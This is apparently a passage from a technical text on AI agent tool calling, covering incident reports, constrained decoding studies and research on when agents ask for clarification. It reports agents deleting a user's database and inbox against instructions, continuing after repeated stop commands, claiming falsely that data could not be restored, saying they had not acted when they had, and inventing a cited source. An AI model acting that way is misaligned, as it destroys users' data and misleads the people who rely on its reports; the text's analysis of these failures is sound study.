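Incident reports describe single cases, often with screenshots or a transcript. We can't use them to estimate how often failures happen, because people mostly publicize the dramatic or funny ones. But they sometimes show what an agent did between the request and the damage.

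Many incident reports include the agent's explanation of what went wrong, which deserves much less weight than the record of its actions. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model writes a plausible answer from the text it can see, usually the conversation and any notes it kept. It has no stored record of why it chose a particular value earlier.

Agents can also be wrong about facts they could have checked. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, and told him that it was impossible to restore. He tried anyway and succeeded, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*.

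#### 72 eggs

*AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes a conversation between the investor Matt Smith and his shopping agent, which Smith posted as a screenshot in November 2026. The agent wrote that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart, and Smith reported that 72 eggs had arrived at his house.

Smith asked why. The agent replied that it could find no note explaining the number, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. When Smith answered that his list had no line for eggs, the agent withdrew that explanation and apologized for adding eggs without any reason.

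The order and the delivery are reasonably well documented for an anecdote, though they depend on Smith's account. The misreading is not well documented. It was the agent's guess, and the one person who knew the list contradicted it. The agent may have misread some other line, or invented an item that matched nothing in the photo. If the agent had written out the list as it understood it before shopping, that copy would have shown whether eggs were added when it read the photo or later.

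No schema check would have stopped the order, since four is a valid number of cartons. The agent referred to "the cart you checked out", which suggests that Smith approved the purchase himself without noticing the eggs.

#### The inbox that lost an instruction

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to tidy her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". On 23 February 2026 she posted on X that it had started deleting her inbox anyway.

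Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post on his weblog and described the screenshot. The agent was running commands to delete messages in bulk, including one it had labelled a "nuclear option", which covered everything older than 15 February that was not on its list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She told the agent not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02 and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. It kept running commands, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes by hand.

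Accounts differ on how many of the Meta safety director's emails the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that it deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails.

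Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process. A harness compacts a conversation when it outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once. OpenClaw's documentation, which TechBriefly (2026) quotes, describes compaction as summarizing the older part of the conversation. A summary that kept the task and dropped the restriction would leave the agent with "tidy this inbox" and no reason to wait. This fits the experiments in which restrictions weakened or vanished when one agent rewrote them for another. It also fits the workflow's earlier record, since it had run properly for weeks on a small test inbox, where the conversation presumably never grew long enough to need a summary.

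This is still Yue's inference, though, and she wasn't certain of it. Nobody has published the summary. When someone suggested that other standing instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but might have missed something and hadn't worked that part out.

A lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop. She sent those messages after the compaction, so it cannot have removed them. Perhaps the harness held new messages back until the running task had finished, or perhaps the model received them and kept deleting. The screenshot is consistent with both explanations, which call for different fixes.

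The agent later agreed that it had broken Yue's instruction, and wrote that it had saved the rule to its memory and that this "won't happen again". This apology adds no evidence about the cause, because Yue had already told the agent what it had done wrong. The agent could have written it whether the instruction had dropped out of a summary or had stayed in its context.

#### The folder that didn't exist

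In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security firm Cyware, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move the files from some of his experiments into a new folder. The agent issued a command to create the folder, then moved the files one at a time. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command had failed but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and the moves overwrote all but one of the files.

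Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* quotes Ars Technica's explanation of the overwriting. When a file is moved to a folder that doesn't exist, Windows renames the file to the folder's name. Every move is valid, but each new file gets the same name and replaces the previous one, so only the last file survives.

The agent had understood Gupta's request correctly but was mistaken about the state of the computer, and each later command depended on that mistake. Like the planted errors that triggered no message, the mistake caused damage through a series of commands that seemed to succeed.

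It is less clear whether the agent misread anything. Gemini told Gupta that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently", according to Mashable as quoted by Slashdot. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) instead reported that the agent misinterpreted a failed command. The model was at fault if it ignored an error message, but if no message came back, the fault lay at least partly in the software that ran the command, as in many of the Windows calls that Yang and colleagues replayed. The word "likely" shows that Gemini was guessing, and its admission of "gross incompetence" doesn't make the guess more reliable.

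Unlike most incidents, this one had a public transcript, which Gupta published with his report on GitHub. He has since deleted the report, according to ITPro, and the transcript would in any case show only what came back to the agent. In *Remediation*, an engineer's reading of this incident and Replit's, Vanlightly notes that the agents were no better at recovering from the damage than at avoiding it. Gupta himself blamed the lack of a "read after write" check in Gemini CLI, according to dev.ua's *I have completely and catastrophically failed you*. Listing the new folder before moving anything into it would have shown that it did not exist, whether or not the failed command had returned an error.

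## Forcing the output into a valid format

A schema check catches a malformed call only after the model has written it. Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break the format as the model writes, so the harness never receives a malformed call. Like a schema check, it would still have let the order for 72 eggs through.

### From schema to mask

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by those probabilities. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the software picks a token.

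Before the model starts, a program turns the schema into rules that code can follow. Outlines, an open-source library, builds a finite-state machine, which is a set of states that each specify which characters can come next and which state each one leads to. XGrammar, another library, compiles a grammar, which can also keep track of nested brackets. At each step, the software looks up the current state and applies a mask, which sets to zero the probability of every token that could not lead to a valid output. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1, picks a token and moves to the next state.

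Suppose the schema for `update_event` requires `start` to begin with four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits. The model cannot write "next Friday" there, because the first character has to be a digit. Once it has written `2026-12-1`, the probabilities for the next token might be these:

| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| `1` (11 December) | 0.50 | 0.53 |
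| `8` (18 December) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Any other digit | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0 |

The mask allows both Fridays. The software divides both of their probabilities by 0.95, so the odds between them stay at 5 to 4, and a model that favors the wrong Friday still favors it by the same ratio.

A developer can narrow the schema further. After `find_events` returns its three entries, the harness can list their identifiers as the only permitted values of `event_id` and rule out dates in the past. The model then can't invent an identifier, but all six `update_event` calls from the original example are still possible. Building a schema for each request also requires a library that compiles schemas quickly. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports that XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds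 on average, depending on the model.

### More valid answers, fewer right ones

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how the mask affects three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's device. Each model answered 1,000 short problems, including arithmetic, logic and tracking who holds an object. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in another a mask enforced it.

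| Share of answers | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced by the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid and wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | Under 0.1% |

With the mask, validity rose from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy, including right answers inside broken JSON, fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. For software that can use only valid JSON, accuracy fell just one point, from 12.0% to 11.0%. However, that software could no longer use invalid JSON as a warning, and nearly all the answers it would have rejected became wrong answers that it accepts. Without the mask, a harness could ask again whenever the JSON was invalid. If each new attempt had the same chances as the first, it would end up with a right answer 19.5% of the time (12.0 divided by 61.5), against 11.0% with the mask. Real retries would help less, since hard problems tend to fail repeatedly.

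These models got at most one problem in five right, so the trial is weak evidence about tasks a model can do. Ray also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 meeting requests, each stating the date, time, length, attendee and topic. The calls were always valid, but 91.5% were right with only a prompt and 48.0% with the mask. In 102 of the 104 failures with the mask, only the duration was wrong. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became a tool call for 180 minutes.

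A larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, also lost accuracy. In Ray's test on the short problems, its accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7% when a mask enforced the JSON. But when Chavan ran five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 other tasks, the mask made the content of the answers more accurate for four of them. Without constraints, four of the five broke the schema on one to three tasks, and with either library none did. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks, where the schema required a number. With the mask, they wrote the correct numbers.

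The mask did not add missing steps. One task needed a web search and then an email, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, with or without the mask. The schema accepted one or more calls. If it had required two, the model would have had to write a second call even for requests that need only one. Llama-3.2-1B wrote both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

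Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison on BFCL, a leaderboard that grades each call against an answer key. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. Enforcement raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls that were valid from 84.5% to 100%, but its accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. If enforcement broke no correct calls, about two thirds of the calls it made valid were still wrong.

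### Where the accuracy goes

It seems odd that a mask could make answers worse, since it removes only outputs that the software would reject anyway. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions it can't. The prompt, the reasoning before the answer and the required format must be the same with and without the mask, and the right answer must fit the format. Then

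P(right, with mask) = P(right, without mask) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t on the way to the right answer. In the calendar example it was 0.95. No Z exceeds 1, so the division can only raise the chance of the right answer or leave it unchanged.

The mask can still make a particular wrong answer much more likely. Suppose a user wants to fly to San Francisco, and the airline's tool accepts only "Oakland" and "San Diego". Without a mask, the model writes "San Francisco" 60% of the time, "Oakland" 30% and "San Diego" 10%, so it starts with "San" 70% of the time. The mask allows "San", because "San Diego" begins with it, and then allows only "Diego". The user now gets Oakland 30% of the time, as before, and San Diego 70% of the time instead of 10%. Without the mask, the harness would have rejected 60% of the calls, and the model could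 have told the user that the airline doesn't fly to San Francisco.

Choosing among complete valid outputs would give Oakland 75% of the time (0.3 out of 0.4). Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) explain in *The Format Tax* that nobody can compute this choice exactly in practice, so researchers have developed approximations.

Ray's scheduling result is harder to reconcile with the proof. The model's calls were all valid without the mask, so a mask that removed only invalid outputs would have had almost nothing to remove. Something else must have differed between the two conditions. The decoder may have imposed a field order or spacing that the validity check did not require, which would rule out many correct calls. The serving software may also have caused the loss. Ray treats the loss as a property of the whole serving setup, and found that one of the other models scored differently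 on two serving systems.

The condition that fails most often is that the format must not change the model's reasoning. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) ask a model for x in 3(2x − 1) = 81, with an output format that has room only for the final answer. Under the mask, the model writes 27, the result of the first step (81 ÷ 3), instead of the correct answer, 14. Models work through problems by writing out the steps, which this format prevents.

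Reddy and colleagues blame the mask itself. A model would normally begin its reply with a word such as "Ok", so the opening bracket is an unlikely token, and a run of forced tokens like this pushes the model into text that is unusual for it. On the competition problems in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B solved 71.4% with a plain prompt and 71.2% when the prompt also described the JSON format, but 43.6% when a mask enforced it. This comparison separates the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of the mask, but if the masked format had no room for reasoning, as in the example, it can't show whether the unlikely tokens or the missing reasoning caused the drop.

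Lee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using formats that included a section for reasoning. They tested 72 combinations of six open-weight models, three benchmarks and four formats. The format changed accuracy significantly in 39 combinations, and in 36 of those the change already appeared when the prompt asked for the format but no mask enforced it. The difference in space for reasoning may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

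Verma's figures also suggest that the loss depends on how much a model has to work out. On school mathematics, the mask lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.3 points, but Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2. On BFCL, where the model mostly has to pick a function and copy values from the request, the mask did not lower the same Llama model's score. A calendar call is closer to BFCL, but turning "next Friday" into a date takes a small calculation.

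### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

The remedy is to let the model write freely and apply the mask only to the final output. In Reddy and colleagues' method, the model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the JSON under the mask with both the question and the draft in view. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 15.2% to 39.0% and that of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 86.4% to 95.2%. The recovery was only partial on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-7B rose from 43.6% to 52.8% but reached 71.4% with a plain prompt.

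Lee and colleagues found that answering freely and reformatting in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of their 72 combinations and worsened it in 2. Letting the model think privately before a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. A second call roughly doubles the tokens. Nguyen and colleagues instead let the model reason freely until it wrote a particular token that turned the mask on, which added fewer than 15 tokens to each answer.

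Newer commercial models may not need the help. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano scored between 2.0 points lower and 7.6 points higher when a mask enforced JSON than when they answered freely. But GPT-5.4-nano lost 59.4 points on mathematics when the mask enforced XML instead, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Lee and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on JSON and that this training didn't carry over to XML. They also warn against applying their results to function calling, where a constraint can encode what makes a call correct as well as how it is formatted.

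Training can also adapt a model to its constraints. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that raised the quality of constrained output by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes, without slowing generation. The reward is higher when a second, unchanged model could reconstruct the input from the output. This should discourage omissions, since the second model could not reconstruct "except the Acme invoice" from a note that left it out.

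None of these methods corrects a misreading. If the draft wrongly gives the date of "next Friday" as the 11th, the formatting step will write the 11th, even if its input includes the request, because it is meant only to format the draft.

### A mask that blocked the tools

Constrained decoding can stop a model from calling tools altogether. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, found this while testing models for a service at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values from electronic component datasheets. The agent had tools for opening and searching datasheets, and had to return its answer as JSON. To guarantee JSON output, the developers attached the answer's schema to every request.

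With Anthropic's models, the schema applied only to the last message, after the agent had finished using its tools. The software that served Qwen3.5-27B applied the same setting as a mask from the first token. A tool call starts with a special token that the answer's schema doesn't allow, so the mask blocked every tool call.

The model filled in the JSON without opening the datasheet and invented the passage it cited. It did this for every value in the test and passed, because the values were right. The values may have come from its training data, since the datasheets are public, or from the prompts, which a later review found had been leaking the graded answers.

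No error message appeared, and the test checked only whether the value matched the datasheet. Someone noticed the problem while reading a trace that contained no tool calls. Ye and Lin then removed the setting and had the model submit its answer through a tool call, which worked with every provider. They also wrote a rule that flags any answer produced without a call to a document tool, and it raised no false alarms on 207 sound runs.

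The same service later failed in another way. After a change to the server, Qwen3.6-27B stopped making proper calls when a tool's schema was large. Instead, it repeated one token until it reached the output limit, and the server still reported every request as successful.

### Naming tools in plain text

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, drop JSON instead of enforcing it. Their prompt lists the available tools in ordinary language. The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning, then the name of every tool followed by YES or NO. In their customer service example, a line might read "Talk to a Human – YES". A short program finds the YES lines and runs those tools, and a separate model call writes the reply to the user.

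One study tested ten models on 32 invented messages to a music venue's support desk and a mental health assistant, for a total of 6,400 trials. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools. Accuracy was 69.1% with the models' built-in tool calling and 87.5% with plain text. Using plain text raised accuracy by 26.1 percentage points for open-weight models and 10.6 for closed ones.

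The experiment can't show that JSON caused the difference, because the plain-text version also makes the model reason first, consider every tool by name, and choose tools in a separate step from replying. Johnson and colleagues themselves suggest that the last two changes and the shorter prompts may each have helped. The plain-text version also requires a format, since the model must answer YES or NO, but that format is less restrictive than JSON.

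Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment with their own code on 14 models. Plain text again scored higher than structured calls, 62.3% to 47.4%, but part of that gap comes from a scoring rule that gives zero to any condition in which nearly every trial ended in an error. Without the rule, structured calls scored 51.9%. The replication did not support the claim that plain text made results less variable.

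Individual models changed a great deal between the two studies.

| Model | Johnson and colleagues: structured → plain text | Somma and colleagues: structured → plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 94% | 18.8% → 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 92% | 80.3% → 81.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% → 90% | 67.8% → 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% → 95% | 82.1% → 48.3% |

The same model fell from 85% to 18.8% on the same structured task, which suggests a problem with the test software more than with the model. The second study's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are also incomplete. Some of the advantage of plain text in both studies may therefore come from badly connected structured calls. That advantage still matters to a builder whose model is badly connected, but better support for structured calls would also fix the problem.

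Neither study tested tools that take arguments. The calendar assistant could name `update_event` in plain text, but it would still have to write the event and the date in some form that code can read, and all three misreadings of the request were in one of those two arguments.

### What the mask is good for

Constrained decoding removes malformed output, which can help small models a great deal. In Chavan's tasks, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with XGrammar scored 0.986 for content, while a 3-billion-parameter one without it scored 0.777. With XGrammar, the larger model scored 0.991, so size still helped a little. Verma found that enforcing JSON slowed generation only modestly, by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27, on a current serving system.

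The benefit is larger for models that are worse at keeping to a format. Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a text at once, so they can produce pieces that are each valid but don't fit together. If both "1." and ".1" are acceptable numbers, such a model can take the full stop from each and write "..". *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) introduced a method that samples only from complete sequences the state machine accepts. On BFCL's set of calls contributed by users, the method raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always took its most likely tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it drew them at random.

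A narrow schema can also improve accuracy when the developer knows something about the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four or eight names, and a schema that allowed only four or eight letters improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. The same kind of limit does harm when it excludes the right answer, as the airline's list of cities shows, so a schema should include a value such as "not available".

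The main benefit of a guaranteed format for the code that receives a call is uniformity. Developers don't need code that repairs broken JSON or guesses what a stray sentence meant, so they can spend the effort on checking values. The failures can become uniform as well. Without the mask, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced 17 bad meeting requests, with wrong durations, wrong topics or both. With the mask it produced 104, but every one had a wrong duration, so a single rule comparing the duration with the number in the request would have caught them all. To find such a pattern, a developer has to count wrong answers in valid format separately from invalid ones, with and without the mask, on the model that will do the work.

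## Asking the user or declining to act

The schema for `update_event` requires a start time. If a user writes only "Move my budget call with Sam", a model that calls the tool has to put some date in that field, and constrained decoding guarantees that it will. The model could instead ask which day the user wants or decline to make the call, but models often guess, as they did when Xiong and colleagues deleted details from requests.

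Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, attribute models' guessing of missing arguments to next-token training. A model learns to continue text plausibly, and after `"start":` the plausible continuation is a date, even if the user gave none. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and scoring may be another cause. A test that counts only completed tasks gives full marks for a lucky guess and none for asking a question, so training on such scores would favor guessing.

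The researchers had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 tools and sorted the faulty ones. Of the faulty requests, 56.0% lacked a necessary detail, 17.3% contained an error, 15.3% asked for something the tools could not do, and 11.3% had more than one possible meaning, as "next Friday" does. The researchers built a test, Noisy-ToolBench, by introducing the same faults into 200 clear requests. A program simulated the user and answered only questions that resembled the expected question.

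The table covers the requests that were missing a detail. The first figure in each cell is for an ordinary prompt, and the second is for a prompt with instructions to check for gaps before each call and ask about them.

| Model | Asked the expected question | Made the correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% → 90% | 48% → 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% → 54% | 26% → 50% |
| o3-mini | 0% → 78% | 16% → 54% |
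| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% → 80% | 22% → 52% |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, hardly ever asked the user a question until the prompt told them to. Asking did not guarantee a correct call. GPT-4o asked the expected question 90% of the time but made the correct calls only 58% of the time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

People also leave out details and supply them later. To test how models handle this, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including writing code and making tool calls. In one arithmetic problem, the first message asks only how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Fifteen models attempted each task ten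 times with the complete instruction, ten times with all the pieces in one list, and ten times with one piece per message.

Giving models the pieces of an instruction as a list lowered scores by about 5% on average, and spreading the pieces over several messages lowered them by 39%. On the tool-call task, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7% with the complete instruction to 62.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 95.4% to 33.3%. Models tended to propose a full solution early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to build on it even when new details contradicted it. Models' better runs scored 16% lower on average, and the gap between their better and worse runs more than doubled.

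Restating the request at the end of the conversation recovered only part of the loss. GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the user gave the request in pieces, 76.6% when the user also restated all the pieces at the end, and 90.9% when it received the same list in a fresh conversation. The final message was much the same in the last two cases, so the earlier conversation, which contained the model's own wrong attempts, lowered the score by about 14 points.

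Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Training may reduce the weakness further. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models lost at least 31% on school mathematics problems that arrived in pieces. A self-training method recovered 75% to 100% of that loss, but it made the smallest model less accurate on complete requests.

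### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant should ask when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of asking. Let p be the chance that its best guess is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and c the cost of a question to the user. If the answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

p × L > c

If the assistant might still get it wrong after hearing the answer, with probability r, then p − r replaces p.

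Suppose the calendar assistant assigns a 60% probability to "next Friday" meaning 11 December and 40% to it meaning 18 December. Its best guess is the 11th, which is wrong 40% of the time. Suppose also that reading and answering a question takes the user half a minute.

| Action | Cost if the date is wrong | Expected cost of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the calendar entry, and the user always notices a mistake | 1 minute to fix it | 0.4 minutes | Guess |
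| Move the calendar entry, and one mistake in ten goes unnoticed and costs an hour | 6.9 minutes on average | 2.8 minutes | Ask |
| Send Sam a message that cannot be recalled | 20 minutes of apology and rescheduling | 8 minutes | Ask |

For the message, a question is worth asking whenever the chance of error exceeds 2.5%. For the calendar entry that the user always checks, the chance would have to exceed 50%, and with only two possible dates the likelier one is wrong at most half the time. The second row differs from the first only in whether the user notices the mistake, and that difference reverses the decision. An assistant can therefore move the entry at once, tell the user that the call is now on "Friday 11 December", and wait for a reply before writing to Sam.

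The rule needs a usable estimate of p, but models tend to be overconfident. The source of the agent's uncertainty also matters. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that a shopping agent may report low confidence because many shirts look alike or because the user never gave a size. Asking the user helps mainly with the missing size. At every step, Matsnev's agents scored their confidence in the action and how incomplete the request seemed. When the incompleteness score passed a threshold, code replaced the agent's action with a question.

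He tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail. The score, F1, is high only if an agent asks when it needs to and seldom asks otherwise. On the household tasks, two numbers gave an average F1 73% higher than a single confidence number, and 36% higher than a single number that the agent could also look back on in later steps. On the shopping tasks, two numbers did best for every model. The threshold in this method does not depend on how much harm a wrong action would do. By the rule above, a developer should set it much lower for `send_message` than for `update_event`.

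### Choosing the question

An assistant that decides to ask can choose the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. This expected reduction is called the question's information gain. Researchers measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose the assistant gives a 50% probability that the user means the budget call and 25% to each of the other two calls. Whichever call the user means, the assistant is 60% sure of the 11th. Its total uncertainty is 2.47 bits.

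| Question | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Sam Okafor or Sam Reyes? | 0.81 bits |
| The 11th or the 18th? | 0.97 bits |
| The budget, contract or weekly call? | 1.50 bits |

The last question gains the most information, and it also makes the first unnecessary. But information gain doesn't reflect how much each doubt matters. Asking whether the entry should be blue or green could gain a full bit while barely helping the user. When some mistakes are worse than others, it is better to ask the question that most reduces the expected harm.

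Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an agent. They rewarded it according to how much the user's answer raised the probability it assigned to the user's real goal. During training, a simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, so that vague questions would not earn the reward. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, this raised the success rate by 3.7% on average across five agents and added 0.3 steps.

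The training reward mattered more than the number of questions. In one comparison, agents succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with no questions and on 14.9% when the untrained model asked an average of 4.2 questions per task. After the model was rewarded for information gain, it asked an average of 1.3 and success rose to 17.8%. Rewarding it instead for a judge's rating of question quality lowered success to 13.2%. Success rates were low throughout, which limits what we can conclude about capable agents.

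Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used a method called CIGAsk to train a model on both when and how to ask for clarification. The reward for how it asked was the increase in the probability that a separate, unchanging model gave to the correct answer after seeing the user's reply. For when to ask, the model gained 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous query, lost 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear query, and scored 0 for answering a clear query directly.

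The test used 1,952 questions about financial tables. Some were ambiguous, for example because the table held figures for two years and the question named neither. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap with the correct answer.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Prompted to ask first, always | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
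| Prompted to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Trained on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Trained with CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

When the prompt left the choice to the model, it asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. After training with CIGAsk, it asked more often about the ambiguous ones. However, only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the test set had the same share, about three in five of the trained model's clarifying questions were unnecessary. The training also needs queries labeled as ambiguous or clear, and the tests covered question answering, not tool use.

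### Long tasks with a detail missing

In a conversation, an unnecessary question takes a few seconds, but an agent that works alone for an hour may have to wait for the answer or interrupt someone. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LHAW* by removing one or two details from long office, coding and tool-use tasks. They ran agents on the altered tasks to find out which details mattered, and kept 285 of those tasks. They then added an `ask_user` tool, through which a simulated user would supply only the missing details.

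The table gives results for the 100 tool-use tasks. A model passed a task if at least one of its three runs succeeded.

| Model | Original task | Detail removed | Detail removed, with `ask_user` | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

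The size of the fall is partly due to selection. The researchers used only tasks that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had all passed in their original form, and every trial run had failed on half of the altered versions they used. The recovery is more informative than the fall. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gained about the same from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked roughly twice as many questions.

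Models also differed in whether they asked. On coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and its pass rate did not improve. It already passed 79% of the altered tasks, though, perhaps because code and tests often contain the missing detail.

Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting it, because agents tended to make a confident assumption about the phrase, while a gap was easier to notice. "Next Friday" is closer to a vague phrase than to a missing detail. The benchmark covers missing details but not requests with two valid meanings.

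In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also measured whether agents ask or refuse when they shouldn't. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The tasks in each pair differ only by one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing value, an ambiguous instruction or a failed tool. A model gets credit for a pair only if it completes the sound task and refuses or asks for clarification on the other, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

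The 17 models got 45.7% of pairs right on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5%. Models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly and 59.1% of the others. On average, they got 51% of pairs right when a value was missing and 39% when an instruction was ambiguous, which fits the finding about vague phrases. Each model attempted each task once. The newest models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

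Agents should hold back more readily when an action changes records than when the user only wants a report, because a wrong change can do more harm. The tested models did not do this. When a model had completed the sound task in a pair, it correctly held back on the flawed one 57.2% of the time if the task changed records and 58.6% of the time if it only required a report. In one task with contradictory instructions about rebooking a flight, seven models cancelled the existing flight before pointing out the contradiction.

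Agents acted and then told the user that they had not in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which they should have held back. GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of such runs on tasks that changed records. This is worse than an ordinary wrong action, because a user who believes nothing has happened has no reason to look for damage.

### The cost of interrupting people

Pu and colleagues varied how busy the user seemed. For the tool-use tasks, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was either waiting to answer questions, available but busy with other work, or a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Being able to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive, so it got about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as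 many questions. A short note in the prompt was enough to change how often the agent asked, so a developer can adjust this without training.

The burden of a question also depends on what else the user has to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that work for one person who checks in only occasionally. Each agent lacks one piece of information and can search old records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that does not depend on it. The model assigns penalties to delay, each search, each notification and the time the person spends answering.

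Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 30%, the second with 21% if the first fails, and the third with 14% if both fail. At some point, asking the user is more efficient than searching again. An agent with other work to do can do better by asking earlier, because the user can answer while it works. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

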